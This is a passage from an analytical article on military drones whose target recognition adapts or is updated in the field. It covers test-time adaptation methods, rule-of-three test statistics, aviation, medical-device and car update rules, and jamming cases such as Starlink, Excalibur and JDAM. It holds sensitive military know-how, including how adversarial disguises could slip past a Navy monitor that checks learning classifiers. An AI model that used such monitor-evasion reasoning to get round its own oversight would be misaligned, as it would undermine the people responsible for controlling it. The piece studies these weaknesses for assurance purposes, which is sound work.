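Tent recalculates μ and σ, the average and spread of the numbers, from the incoming images. After each batch, it also slightly adjusts γ and β, a scale and a shift set during training, to reduce the entropy. Because γ and β make up less than 1% of the model's parameters, the calculation takes fairly little computing power and the model keeps most of what it learned in training.

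If Tent adjusted the model to one image at a time, it could reach zero entropy by giving all the probability to whichever class was already most likely, and the model would then classify the tank under the net as a truck with complete confidence. Wang and colleagues therefore used batches of 64 or 128 images, so that one adjustment had to suit all of them.

On ImageNet-C, a standard collection of photographs with 15 kinds of degradation at five levels of severity, Tent had an error rate of 44.0%. Recalculating μ and σ alone gave 49.9%, and the best earlier method, which trained the model on noisy images in advance, gave 50.2%. But Tent makes a model more confident in its guesses, which does not help when most of them are wrong. In one experiment, a model trained on handwritten digits misread 71.3% of the house numbers in street photographs before adaptation and 79.8% after.

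Disguises are harder to adapt to than fog, which is a serious problem for military use. Fog changes every image in a batch in much the same way, so rescaling can partly correct for it. A disguise changes one object in a few images, and the opponent has chosen it to make the wrong answer look likely. Mistakes can also build up, because each adjustment builds on earlier ones. The survey *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) describes this risk and cites a finding that adapting to high-entropy images, which the model is unsure how to classify, can lower accuracy. Some later methods skip such images, which probably means skipping many of the new disguises.

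Small computers further limit adaptation. *BoTTA* (2025) tested adaptation methods under conditions typical of phones and similar devices, with few images and few kinds of object. One method made a model 2.25 times as accurate after 512 images and raised peak memory use on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, by only 8%. A camera recording 30 frames a second collects 512 images in about 17 seconds, but on a drone's approach nearly all of them show the same field. *BoTTA* recommends adapting periodically instead of continuously.

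Following a target is easier than identifying it. *Test-Time Selective Adaptation for Cross-Modal UAV Object Tracking with Token Shift* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for adapting a drone's tracker as it switches between an ordinary and a thermal camera. The method creates two checks of its own. It shifts the internal map of the image by a known distance and tests whether the tracker's answer moves by the same distance. It also uses the current frame to locate the target in the previous one, where the tracker has already recorded a position. If the tracker's response is too scattered, the method skips the update. Xiao and colleagues report better tracking than earlier adaptation methods on a public collection of drone footage. Neither check involves knowing what the object is, since a person or another system supplies the starting position. The method could therefore help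 a drone keep following a tank that a pilot has picked, but not decide whether the object is a tank.

### A memory beside a frozen network

Changing a network's parameters can damage what it already knows, an effect called *catastrophic forgetting*. In *Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI*, Singh, Pancholi and colleagues (2026) avoid this by freezing the network after laboratory training and storing everything learned later in a separate memory.

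Each entry in the memory stores a situation and the movement that worked in it. For example, a drone that learned in the laboratory to fly around a damaged building may meet one with an awkward obstacle beside it. The system finds the closest stored case, adapts that flight path to the new scene, checks that the path is feasible and flies it. The system can flag the scene as unusual if the frozen network's confidence drops or if the scene lies near the edge of what the stored case covers. If the onboard sensors then confirm that the manoeuvre succeeded, the system saves the new path as another entry and starts from it on the next similar flight. This requires no human labelling or retraining. The system gradually drops unused entries and merges near-duplicates to stay within a fixed amount of memory. Engineers can inspect or delete an entry, which is much harder to do with a change spread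 across a network's parameters.

Singh and colleagues tested the system on a robot arm, a robot dog, a humanoid, a four-rotor drone and an off-road vehicle. They varied conditions such as viewpoint, lighting and object position, and let the system save new cases as it went. Success on individual skills, averaged over five skill families, rose from 74.0% to 87.9%. Success on whole tasks rose much less, and on the drone it went from 71.5% to 73.9%. That is about two more successes in 90 drone trials (three runs of 30), and the paper gives no confidence intervals. However, rival methods that adapted to the same varied conditions reached only 48.7% to 53.1% on the drone.

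The result on forgetting is clearer. When five simulated environments were learned one after another, the success rate in the earlier ones fell by an average of 0.5 percentage points, compared with 11.4 points for LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added parameters. Singh and colleagues did not repeat this test on the physical machines.

The paper acknowledges what remains unmeasured, including how quickly the system can save a case on real hardware and how often it saves a wrong one. A wrong entry can persist, and the system may reuse it. Six of the ten authors work for Skylark Labs, the company behind the system, and no outside group has reported repeating the experiments. The most important limit for weapons is that the tested system learned new ways of moving in known kinds of task but did not change its own perception in the field. The paper states that its results "do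 not imply autonomous weapon selection or engagement".

### Pooling what many drones learn

Most drones in a large force would meet the same fog or netting. Having each learn about it separately would be wasteful, and many lack the computing power to do so. *AdaptFly* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a scheme for mixed fleets in which the drones with more computing power do the learning and the others use the results.

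Every drone carries the same frozen network, which labels each pixel of an image as road, building, vehicle and so on. To adapt, a drone adds a small set of extra numbers, called a *prompt*, to the network's input, which changes the network's output but not its parameters. A detector monitors the network's internal activity for signs that conditions have changed. A strong drone, with a computer capable of at least 30 trillion operations per second, then searches for a better prompt by trying variations and keeping those that work best, and stores the result in a shared memory. A weak drone, with less than a third of that computing power, looks up the stored prompt that best matches the current scene and does no learning itself.

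A typical prompt for a weak drone has about 3,000 to 12,000 numbers. At four bytes each, that is under 50 kilobytes, which even a poor link could send quickly. Chen and colleagues report better accuracy than unchanged models and earlier adaptation methods on two collections of drone images, and they flew a real drone at dusk and in rain. They designed the scheme for traffic monitoring, farming and disaster response, where nobody is trying to block the drones' communications.

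Learning in flight is attractive because jamming can block updates, but heavy jamming also hinders pooling, since a drone that cannot receive an update cannot receive another drone's prompt either. Sharing would have to wait until the drones landed or reached an area with less jamming. A single-use attack drone never lands, so anything it learns in its last minute is lost unless it can transmit it before impact. Pooling therefore suits reconnaissance drones and reusable interceptors better than FPVs.

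### What is in service

The fielded examples are modest. Some Russian FPVs and Ukrainian radio programs change channel automatically under jamming, but it is unclear whether any of them records what worked, as the four-channel radio does. A US jamming pod called Angry Kitten received new software between flights during an operational assessment, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *New combat pod system wakes up with software updates during test*. People controlled this very short update cycle, and the pod did not have to learn anything in the air.

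Learning jammers have reached the demonstration stage. BLADE flew in 2016, and ARC worked in BAE's test environment. DARPA now lists BLADE as complete but doesn't say whether any US service adopted it. While the tests were still under way, Paul Tilghman, a DARPA programme manager, said in AFCEA's *Smarter AI for Electronic Warfare* that the technology would be available in five to ten years. Shephard Media estimated that a learning airborne jammer was at least ten years away. In 2026 Haigh blamed procurement rules, contract timelines and the separation between military services for the delay, more than any gap in the science. She recommends moving towards full learning in small steps, beginning with better recognition of unfamiliar signals.

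Vision models that adapt in use have worked on public image collections and on a few research drones. Online learning for armed drones that recognise their own targets remains a proposal. None of these programmes has publicly fielded a weapon that changes its own target recognition during use. HUR reported no such capability in its findings on the V2U, and the Ukrainian ministry has not described one in its AI-guided drones. A classified system could exist.

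### Correct labels in combat

The difference between radios and target recognition comes largely from labels, the correct answers a system learns from. Analysts can label footage for retraining after the flight, but a drone that learns in flight needs labels on the spot. An attack drone destroys itself just as the answer might become clear, and it gets no answer about a disguised tank it flew past.

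One reply is to limit learning to tasks where the system can observe whether it succeeded. A radio can find out from the receiver whether a burst arrived, and a drone's sensors can confirm that it flew round an obstacle without hitting it. Tilghman thought jamming was an excellent place to begin because engineers are "not asking AI to control a lethal system". He said that a bad choice of jamming signal has small consequences and that the system can correct it almost immediately.

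Another reply is to use *teacher-student* methods, in which a more stable copy of the model labels the objects it is confident about and a second copy trains on those labels. *Robust Online Aero-Engine Blade Defect Detection via Dual-Alignment Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), a paper on inspecting engines, notes that developers have mostly built these methods for driving scenes and everyday objects. In combat, both copies would usually have learned from the same footage, so a camouflage net that fooled one would probably fool the other.

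The system could also ask a person for a label. Liu, Mazumder and colleagues (2022), in *AI Autonomy*, describe a hotel robot that notices an unfamiliar guest, asks for the guest's name, takes some pictures and labels them with the name. They want machines to collect labels this way from people or other machines, without waiting for an engineer to retrain them. A drone could similarly ask its pilot to confirm that an odd shape is a tank. This works only while the link holds, so it is useful for reconnaissance drones on quiet stretches of front but not for drones that are being jammed. If the crew answers after landing, the drone can still learn before its next flight, but by then the crew could also have loaded a new model.

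The four-channel radio detected that A had improved because it sent a few bursts on channels it had rated as poor. Even with a good link, a drone that tested its doubtful classifications in the same way would have to attack objects it had scored as probably not targets, including some ambulances.

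## The case for a fixed, tested version

On a test range, a drone can attack the wrong vehicle without hurting anyone, and testers can count how often it does. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed 240 documented testing practices, observes that test evidence always comes from one particular test article under particular conditions. Applying that evidence to a weapon in the field takes a further argument that both the article and the conditions match. If the troops' drones run the version that the testers flew, it is easy to show that the article matches, and only the conditions remain to be argued.

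The paper covers AI agents for military headquarters and excludes older kinds of machine learning. Established test methods assume that the system being tested does not change, so they suit a frozen vision model better.

### What 300 clean trials show

Suppose testers want to know how often a drone attacks something other than the type of vehicle its crew chose. They fly it n times and it never makes that mistake. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean flights in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

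(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so the limit is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. With 300 flights and no failures, the limit is 1%, so the testers can claim a failure rate "below 1%". A single failure in the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%, and the testers would need about 475 flights in total, with no further failures, to get back below 1%.

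Even a true error rate of 1% may be too high. A force that launched 1,000 such drones a day without pilots to confirm the targets would make about ten wrong attacks daily.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and that p stays the same. Thirty flights against one parked tank on a sunny afternoon are closer to one trial than to thirty, because whatever causes the model to make an error once will probably do so every time. The same goes for consecutive frames of a video. Richard and colleagues warn that linked errors can make the uncertainty look smaller than it is.

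Online learning breaks the second assumption, because a drone that adjusts itself after every flight is a slightly different weapon in each trial. The 300 trials without a failure would at best put an upper bound on its average failure rate during the test, not on the rate for flight 301. The memory system that Singh and colleagues tested on robots has this problem even though its network is frozen, because each saved case can change what the robot does next.

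### A new model in a two-week cycle

Now suppose the developers retrain the model on footage of netted tanks. Retraining usually adjusts parameters that the model uses for every kind of vehicle, so its response to a bare tank or an ambulance may change as well. Strictly, no trials have been run on the new version, so the upper limit on its failure rate is 100%. It will probably do far better than that, but some updates cause a *regression*, in which something that used to work stops working, and testers cannot tell in advance which updates will.

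An army that updates every two weeks has little time to test each version. If developers need five days to collect footage, label it and train the model, and technicians need two days to load it onto the drones, seven days remain for testing. If the range can manage five realistic flights a day, each with a different vehicle, background or approach, testers can complete 35 flights in that time.

| Clean trials | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Time at five flights a day |
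|---|---|---|
| 35 | 8.2% | 7 days |
| 100 | 3.0% | 20 days |
| 300 | 1.0% | 60 days |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 600 days |

After a week of testing with no wrong attacks, the testers still could not rule out a wrong attack on one flight in twelve. If they continued to 300 flights, the troops would by then be using a version four updates newer than the one tested.

An army can ease this limit by spending more. A range with enough vehicles and crews for 43 flights a day would reach 300 within the week, and a single-use drone can fly many trials if it carries no warhead and breaks off before impact. Tests on stored images cost far less and can cover thousands of vehicles in an hour, but they don't test the drone in flight. How much testing an army needs also depends on how it uses the drone. An 8% limit may be acceptable if a pilot checks every target, but not if the drone finds and attacks targets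 on its own near a town.

### Why commanders and lawyers want a weapon they know

Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, distinguish two ways people control a weapon. Direct control includes an operator's ability to override the machine. Indirect control is the trust that people can place in the machine's performance. The first US directive on autonomous weapons, issued in 2012, relied heavily on indirect control. It called for rigorous checks of hardware and software and for realistic tests, while the forces developed training and tactics for the weapon.

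A crew that loses the video link in the last kilometre has only indirect control, based on what it knows about how the drone will behave. That knowledge comes partly from the test report and partly from experience. For example, a crew that has noticed its drones lose trucks driving along a tree line may launch only when the trucks are in the open. An update can make both kinds of knowledge out of date at once, and the crew may not find out until a drone behaves unexpectedly.

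A pilot who approves each target still needs to know when the model tends to be wrong to question its recommendations sensibly. The US delegation to international talks on autonomous weapons, quoted by Firlej and Taeihagh, argued that an operator who only presses a button by reflex to approve recommended strikes exercises little judgment.

The law of armed conflict requires commanders to distinguish military targets from civilians, and to call off an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Humanitarian lawyers argue that commanders cannot estimate that harm for a weapon whose behaviour they cannot predict. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian body that promotes this law, therefore recommended that governments ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain.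 It also recommended banning autonomous weapons that target people, and restricting all others.

The recommendation does not bind any government. In a critique of the 2023 version of the US directive, Human Rights Watch counted the Committee and more than 70 countries among those who consider a treaty with prohibitions and restrictions urgent and achievable. The United States opposed negotiating such a treaty.

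The Committee's test does not automatically favour a fixed version. A frozen neural network can still be unpredictable, since a small change in an image can greatly change the output, as Kapusta and colleagues point out. A drone that gets a new model every month could pass if testers examined each model thoroughly. A weapon that learns in flight would have the most trouble passing, because the version that attacks may not have existed during testing. Predictability is therefore a much stronger argument against online learning than against retraining.

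Human Rights Watch also objects that the 2023 directive aims for "sufficient confidence" in a weapon's robustness, while the old one aimed to "ensure" it. The new wording is weaker, but no amount of testing can ensure that a neural network is robust. The rule of three at least puts a number on that confidence, so lawyers and commanders can argue about whether 8% is sufficient.

### Aviation's rule on learning systems

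The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which regulates civil aviation, has chosen to keep AI models fixed between approved changes. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) includes configuration control (tracking exactly which version is installed where) in the evidence it expects for AI. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes the agency as saying of its proposed AI rules of November 2025 that online learning during operations is, for now, "not permitted in certified environments". Developers have to train the model offline and introduce each new one through a controlled, documented process. Continuous monitoring should detect any drop in performance in service.

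The rules are not yet final. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, public comments closed in March 2026 and EASA still had to respond to them. A second proposal will then apply the general rules to each area of aviation.

EASA's earlier guidance, from 2024, explains how developers can justify trusting a fixed model through *learning assurance*, which means planned steps to show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model performs at a specified level on data it has not seen. But the agency initially excluded AI from the two most safety-critical categories of aircraft equipment. It would accept a model that learns without labelled data, as Tent does when it adapts to fog, only in a category where failures have minor effects.

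In June 2026 EASA proposed extending the guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error, and to systems that operate with no person present. A developer can do all the trial and error in a simulator and freeze the model before applying for approval, so the proposal does not amount to accepting learning in flight.

These rules do not apply to attack drones, and they support only part of the case for a fixed version, because regulators allow updates as long as someone checks each one. An airline can also usually wait a year for a better model. Hazards such as bad weather do not adapt to defeat aircraft, so the old model works about as well as it did before.

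### When the opponent changes and the weapon does not

A drone's test results can go out of date even if nobody changes its software. Suppose the testers flew all 300 trials against tanks without netting, and the opponent then starts covering its tanks with nets. Those trials no longer seem to show how well even the fixed version will perform.

Official documents largely accept this objection. Kapusta and colleagues write that an AI system's performance is likely to shift after deployment when scenarios change as well as when the system is updated, and they define assurance as covering a system only "while operating within its defined scope". The 2023 US directive, as quoted by Human Rights Watch, calls for a new review when an approved weapon's algorithms, operating environment or "expected adversarial countermeasures" change substantially, so freezing the software does not keep an approval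 valid indefinitely.

Suppose half of the opponent's tanks now have the new netting. The 300 trials still support a failure rate below 1% against the other half, but there is no evidence for netted tanks, so the failure rate against them could be as high as 100%. The upper limit on the overall failure rate therefore rises from 1% to 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 100% = 50.5%.

However, testers can repair it with a few extra flights. Thirty clean flights against netted tanks would lower the limit for that half to about 10% and the overall limit to about 5.5%, though the overall figure would have somewhat less than 95% confidence because it combines two separate limits. The same thirty flights with a retrained model would also give 10% for netted tanks, but the testers would then have to start again with bare ones. Testers can keep adding to the evidence about a fixed version as conditions change, whereas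 every update puts at least some of that evidence in doubt.

The repair works only if the old model can still do the job. If the drone flies past every netted tank, thirty more trials will show that it has become useless, so the commander can stop sending it, but they won't enable it to hit the tanks. In that case, a new model with 35 trials behind it may well be the better choice.

New netting changes how tanks look but not how ambulances look, so evidence that the old model doesn't target ambulances should mostly remain valid. That evidence would weaken if the front moved into a town, or if the opponent began carrying troops in civilian vans. It may also no longer apply as soon as the model is retrained to accept less distinct shapes as tanks. A unit with time for only 35 test flights would probably do best to use most of them on civilian vehicles, because its crews will soon see in use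 whether the drone can find a netted tank.

### What carries over to a new version

Some of the earlier testing remains useful when the model changes. Results from flights that measured the battery, the airframe or the radio's range still apply if those parts are the same. Testers can also reuse the test scenarios to run the new model through situations the old one handled poorly.

Some of the evidence about recognition can be saved by comparing the two models. The new version can fail only where the old one failed or where the two behave differently, so:

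new failure rate ≤ old failure rate + share of cases where the versions differ

Testers can measure the last term without labels by running both models on the same recordings. Suppose they have footage of 3,000 separate approaches and the models agree on all of them. By the rule of three, the models differ in less than 0.1% of cases, so an old limit of 1% becomes 1.1%. If the models disagree on 120 approaches, or 4%, the new limit is between 5% and 6%. An analyst can then judge which model was right on those 120, which takes far less work than labelling all 3,000.

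The comparison is weaker when the model steers the drone, because a new version that makes a different choice would fly a different path, and its camera would record things that are missing from the original footage. Testers still need new flights, but they now know which situations to fly first.

Test evidence can go out of date even when a system is not updated, so Richard and colleagues suggest giving it expiry conditions and naming a person responsible for what remains uncertain. They describe a command system that carries its own inferences over from one watch to the next, so its behaviour changes while its version number stays the same and nothing triggers a new test. A drone's test report could similarly lapse after two months, or as soon as crews report a kind of netting that the trials did not include. The responsible officer would then have to order more flights, restrict the drone's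 use or adopt the new version.

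## The case for approving a range of changes in advance

A new version of an autonomous weapon may need senior officials' approval as well as flight tests. The US directive of 2012 required the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and two under secretaries of defence to certify that any non-exempt autonomous weapon met 11 requirements on top of the usual legal and safety rules. In a 2022 commentary for CSIS, a Washington research institute, Gregory Allen asked whether they would have to repeat this review every time developers retrained the model. He feared that repeating it would make an already difficult review impossible to pass.

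Allen proposed that the officials review the process that produces updates. They would judge how developers collect new training data and test each new version, and would list the new features that require another full review. Developers could then release retrained models without going back to the officials, as long as they followed the approved process and added nothing on the list.

It is unclear whether any military has adopted the whole scheme. The 2023 US directive covers part of it by naming kinds of substantial change that require a new review. The 2025 framework for Pentagon AI by Kapusta and colleagues comes closer. Before a system enters service, its developers would write down how people request and review modifications, how they check that each unit has the correct version, and which events trigger a reassessment. Kapusta and colleagues expect retraining to be a common modification.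 However, their framework is a proposal, and it lets each programme choose its own pass marks.

### Planned changes to medical devices

Civilian regulators already approve some changes in advance. US manufacturers generally must apply again to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before they make a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. A December 2022 law lets the agency approve planned changes together with the device. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that manufacturers describe the changes, explain how they will develop and test them, and assess their likely effects.

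Suppose a company sells software that looks for tumours in scans. The company's description of planned changes might include retraining the software to find smaller tumours and accepting images from another make of scanner. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025), the listed changes should be specific, limited and verifiable, and should stay within the device's intended use. The company should also state how often it may release updates.

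The second part is the test protocol. Mondaq's *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices* explains that it covers the data, which parts of the model retraining may alter, the pass marks and the release procedure. The tests must also check that performance has not worsened in areas the company did not mean to change. The company should take test images from several hospitals and keep them separate from the training images. The release procedure includes criteria for *rollback*, or returning a system to an earlier version.

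In the third part, the company weighs the benefits and risks of the planned changes and explains how its tests address the risks.

Once the agency has authorised the plan, the company checks that the plan lists each change in a new version and that it has followed the protocol. If so, it records its reasoning and releases the version. If the version fails a test, or includes a significant change that the plan does not list, the company will probably have to apply again. FDA guidance from before the August 2025 edition warns that a company that departs from its plan can make the device legally "adulterated and misbranded", after which the agency may seize it or seek an injunction.

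The FDA is more permissive than EASA, the aviation regulator, because its guidance also covers software that changes its own model automatically. Companies must still set out in advance which changes the software may make and how they will test those changes.

### Updates to cars

Allen's own comparison was with the car industry, where regulation covers the update process more directly. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (R156) entered into force in January 2021. It has applied to all newly approved car and lorry models in the EU since July 2024, according to *Cyber Security and Software Updating* by VCA, Britain's vehicle approval agency. VCA calls the approach very different from conventional regulations because it relies on auditing how a company works.

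Under the original UN (2021) text, an approval authority first examines the manufacturer's procedures for managing updates and, if they are satisfactory, issues a certificate for up to three years. RDW's *Software updates* explains that the Dutch authority keeps checking during that time and can change or withdraw the certificate early. The approval authority also tests a vehicle of each model to confirm that the company does what its documents describe.

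For each update, the manufacturer then identifies which vehicles should receive it and confirms that it suits their existing hardware and software. The manufacturer also checks whether the update affects any system the authority approved, whether it adds or alters a function, and whether the old test results still cover the vehicle. The manufacturer records the answers and confirms that the update passed its tests. If the update changes the vehicle's approved performance, the manufacturer must notify the authority, which can accept the change or demand a new test report.

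The manufacturer makes the first decision about whether an update matters, so much depends on its honesty. A drone company under pressure from the front would have a strong reason to decide that an update doesn't. Audits can discourage this only if the auditors can see the records and have the authority to stop a release.

Dividing responsibility between authorities has already caused trouble with cars. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, records a German proposal from March 2026 that the same authority should certify a company's update process and approve its vehicles. Germany had found a case in which two authorities shared the work, which made assessment and enforcement harder. Britain replied that the certificate covers a manufacturer's whole organisation, so the change would have huge consequences for companies that deal with several authorities. An army could face the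 same problem if one office approved a supplier's update process and another approved the supplier's drones.

R156 also requires that a car be able to restore its previous software, or enter a safe state, after a wireless update fails or stops halfway. That requirement does not cover an update that installs correctly but then performs badly, so the FDA's rollback criteria are the better guide for a drone whose new vision model is worse than the old one.

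### What a plan for a drone might allow

The table below shows a possible plan in this style for an FPV drone that picks out vehicles and asks its pilot to confirm each target.

| Change | Who decides | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| New frequencies on the existing radio | The unit's technicians | The link passes a ground test |
| Terrain images for a new route | The crew | The images match recent reconnaissance |
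| Vision model retrained for the same types of vehicle | The developer | The model passes fixed tests, including tests on ambulances and civilian trucks |
| Lower confidence threshold for suggesting a target | Weapon reviewers | New review |
| New type of target | Weapon reviewers | New review |
| Removal of the pilot's confirmation | Weapon reviewers | New review |

The first two rows resemble what Ukrainian units already do. The third would save the most time, because a developer could prepare a new model while the old one was still in use and release it as soon as it passed its tests. The plan does not shorten those tests, so a long series of test flights would still delay the new model.

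### Frozen parts and a simple monitor

Engineers can build part of the plan into the drone by freezing the components that decide on force, such as the list of target types, the confidence threshold and the rule that makes the drone wait for the pilot. Other components, such as the one that picks a radio channel, may change or even learn in flight. Haigh's jammer and the robots that Singh and colleagues tested also combine frozen and changing parts, but those designs freeze a large network because it is hard to retrain safely. Here, engineers choose which components to freeze based on what a mistake in each would do.

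A *monitor* is a separate program that checks the changing parts against fixed rules. It should be simple enough for engineers to test thoroughly. Before takeoff, it can calculate a checksum for each frozen file (a short value that changes if the file does) and block the launch if any checksum differs from the approved one. In flight, it can cancel an attack if the drone has left its assigned area or the pilot has not confirmed the target. If the channel-picking software performs badly, the monitor can switch the radio back to a fixed table.

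Such rules work well for facts the drone can measure, like its position, but they can't establish whether an object is a tank, because a program able to judge that would be a vision model with the same weaknesses.

A frozen part can also behave differently after something else changes. For example, testers might have flown the drone in from above, but new navigation software might bring it in low from the side. The vision model would have the same parameters but receive views that nobody had tested. R156 therefore requires manufacturers to identify how an updated system interacts with others. ICAT's *Interpretation Manual AIS 190 SUMS* (2024), which explains India's standard for software updates, includes a similar check on whether an update affects an approval "directly or indirectly".

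### The US Navy's experiment

*Assurance for Deployed Continual Learning Systems* (Goodman, O'Shea and colleagues, 2023) describes a US Navy laboratory's attempt to monitor image recognition itself. The laboratory wanted a camera system on aircraft carriers to track activity on the deck and keep learning as conditions changed. Its design uses several small image classifiers and a manager program that decides how far to trust each one.

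Every classifier has a reserved set of parameters and an active set that keeps learning. The active set can replace the reserved one only under three conditions:

- A human supervisor approves, unless the operators have switched this requirement off.
- The new parameters meet the safety and performance standards.
- The current parameters fail those standards or, if the operators have chosen to maximise performance, do worse than the new ones.

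By default, the system keeps a reserved set of parameters that still works, even if a better one is available. If human approval is switched off, the design becomes a form of online learning with an automatic test. The system has only two sets of parameters, so a force would need to keep another copy to undo a bad replacement.

Incoming images have no labels, so the monitor cannot measure accuracy during use and relies instead on signs of confidence and familiarity. One sign comes from an *autoencoder*, a network that learns to reproduce the images it was trained on. If it reproduces a new image poorly, the image probably differs from the training data. The monitor also keeps a set of labelled images to check whether the classifier has forgotten what it learned earlier. When the system falls short, the monitor can alert users, request retraining or shut the system down.

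Goodman and colleagues tested the design on small images of handwritten digits rotated by different angles. One classifier, trained on digits rotated by up to 10 degrees, identified every test image rotated by 10 to 20 degrees but only 22% of those rotated by 90 to 120 degrees. The autoencoder's errors also grew as the digits were rotated further beyond its training range, so those errors could be used to detect that conditions had changed.

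Retraining gave mixed results. The researchers trained the classifiers on digits rotated by up to 20 degrees, then fed them digits that turned further at each step. Retraining made no significant difference in the trials they described as quickly changing, which had 10 degrees between steps. In the trials they described as slowly changing, it raised accuracy and kept the system usable well beyond its original range, and the monitor warned when versions with slow or no retraining fell below the requirements. However, the steps in these trials were 5 to 20 degrees, so it is hard to tell how much slower the change was. The researchers ran each set only three times.

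The experiment shows that a monitor can detect a gradual, visible change without labels. It did not include an opponent who picks images to make the classifier confidently wrong. A good disguise might look familiar to the autoencoder and receive a high confidence score, in which case the monitor would not flag it. The design also includes components that predict future failures and certify the system for a period ahead, but the researchers left evaluating these components, and testing on more realistic images of a carrier deck, to later work.

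### When the opponent moves outside the range

An opponent has no reason to respond in ways the plan allows for. For example, a plan limited to software changes would not have helped Ukrainian jammer crews against Russian FPVs on 3.3 GHz, because the crews needed new antennas.

Suppose an update inside the range takes two weeks and one outside it takes 26 because it needs a full review. If nine in ten of the necessary changes fall inside, the average wait is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 26 = 4.4 weeks, within the four to six weeks that Molloy gives for major changes to long-range drones. If only half fall inside, the average rises to 14 weeks. The opponent influences that share. Commanders who notice that drones adjust to new netting within weeks but never to tanks hidden under the bodywork of civilian trucks will probably disguise more tanks this way.

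Reviewers could widen the range to include fake trucks, but the drone might then suggest real trucks as targets. A change like this deserves a slow review, as do many others outside the range. Reviewers can save time by examining likely countermeasures before they appear, as long as they guess correctly. While a review is under way, commanders can change tactics or use another weapon.

### Small changes with large effects

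The other objection concerns changes that the plan allows. A reviewer might permit retraining as long as no parameter moves by more than a tiny amount, but in a neural network many tiny changes can add up.

The drone gave the vehicle under a net a probability of 0.6 for "truck" and 0.4 for "tank". Suppose its score for "truck" is the sum of 1,000 inputs, each multiplied by its own parameter. If every input is 0.5 and retraining lowers every parameter by 0.002, the score falls by 1,000 × 0.5 × 0.002 = 1. If the "tank" score stays the same, the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities lowers "truck" from 60% to about 36%, and the drone now suggests "tank". In practice, some changes would cancel out, but training tends to push parameters in directions that alter the answer.

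Retraining only a few parameters doesn't solve this either. Tent, which changes only a tiny share of a vision model's parameters, made one model worse at reading house numbers.

A plan therefore has to limit how the model behaves in tests, as the FDA's check on unintended changes does, and specify which version each update is compared with. If each version may miss one more ambulance in a hundred than the version before, ten updates could add ten misses per hundred without breaking the rule. Comparing every version with the one that reviewers originally approved prevents this. Similarly, under US law, a manufacturer that seeks clearance for a new medical device by comparing it with an existing one that has a change plan must use the existing device as it was before any changes under the plan.

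Tests can only catch failures in situations the testers thought to include, so a plan also needs a rule for rollback after release. The rule might be to return to the old model if pilots reject the new one's suggestions twice as often as the old one's. This would work for drones that need a pilot's approval before attacking. A drone that attacks without needing approval may leave no record of what it hit, so its crew would have little evidence for deciding whether to roll back.

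## Does an update undo what the opponent has learned?

An update meant to defeat a counter is useful only if the weapon works better afterwards. Checking this requires the weapon's success rate before the opponent found the counter, its success rate against the counter, and its success rate after the update. Records from Ukraine rarely contain all three, and other things usually changed in the same weeks. Laboratory researchers can hold everything else constant, but they have worked with photographs and computer files, so their results apply only partly to drones.

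### Starlink in 2022

The best-known successful quick update was to Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. SpaceX sent terminals to Ukraine in February 2022. Its founder, Elon Musk, said Russia had jammed some of them for hours at a time, and that service returned to normal after a software update. On 20 April Dave Tremper, the Pentagon's director of electronic warfare, told a conference that Starlink had "slung a line of code" and that the jamming then stopped working.

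Tremper was describing a news report he had seen, so his remarks are not official confirmation. In the longer quotation in WBZ NewsRadio's *SpaceX 'Rapidly' Fought Off Russian Attempt To Jam Starlink Satellites* (2022), he also hesitates over whether the fix came the next day. Breaking Defense, which covered the same conference, warned that the story depended on Musk's account being accurate. The evidence therefore comes from SpaceX, which did not say how many terminals had lost service or what the update changed.

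The jamming might also have ended because a jammer moved or broke down. Tremper thought that Russian crews were undertrained and found it hard to coordinate their jamming so deep inside Ukraine. Still, Starlink went on working, and Breaking Defense described it in late 2023 as remarkably resilient. By then, according to Major General Kremenetskyi, the Ukrainian attaché, Russian forces had also learned to find and target terminals by looking for places with heavy internet use and other signs of active terminals. A terminal that software has made harder to jam can still be detected, because it has to transmit to work.

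### Excalibur shells and JDAM bombs

Excalibur is an American artillery shell that steers by GPS. According to confidential Ukrainian assessments described by The Washington Post in May 2024, more than 50% of the shells hit their targets in early 2023, but fewer than 10% did several months later. The assessors blamed Russian jamming. Kyiv Post, summarising a New York Times report, gives a starting rate of 55% and says the figures covered nearly 3,000 shells fired between December 2022 and August 2023.

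Excalibur's effectiveness probably did fall, but the size of the fall is uncertain. The assessors warned that crews fired far fewer shells towards the end and that nobody observed where many of them landed. Guided shells from other Western countries also became less effective, including some that do not rely on GPS, and it is unclear why. Something other than jamming, such as targets becoming harder to hit, may therefore have caused part of Excalibur's decline.

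The Excalibur shell shows what a counter can do to a weapon that nobody updates. A Ukrainian official said that Kyiv had reported the problem and received no response, and Washington later stopped sending the shells. A senior US defence official rejected the complaint that the US was slow and said that fixes had sometimes arrived within hours or days, but gave no examples.

Ukraine first used JDAM, an American guidance kit for aircraft bombs, in February 2023. Within weeks, jamming was making the bombs miss by anything from 20 metres to more than a kilometre. *Jamming JDAM*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, discusses leaked American documents that also pointed to Russian jamming. In May, the United States and the manufacturers delivered updated guidance systems that resisted jamming better. But Russian forces stepped up their countermeasures over the summer, and the hit rate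 reached its lowest point in July.

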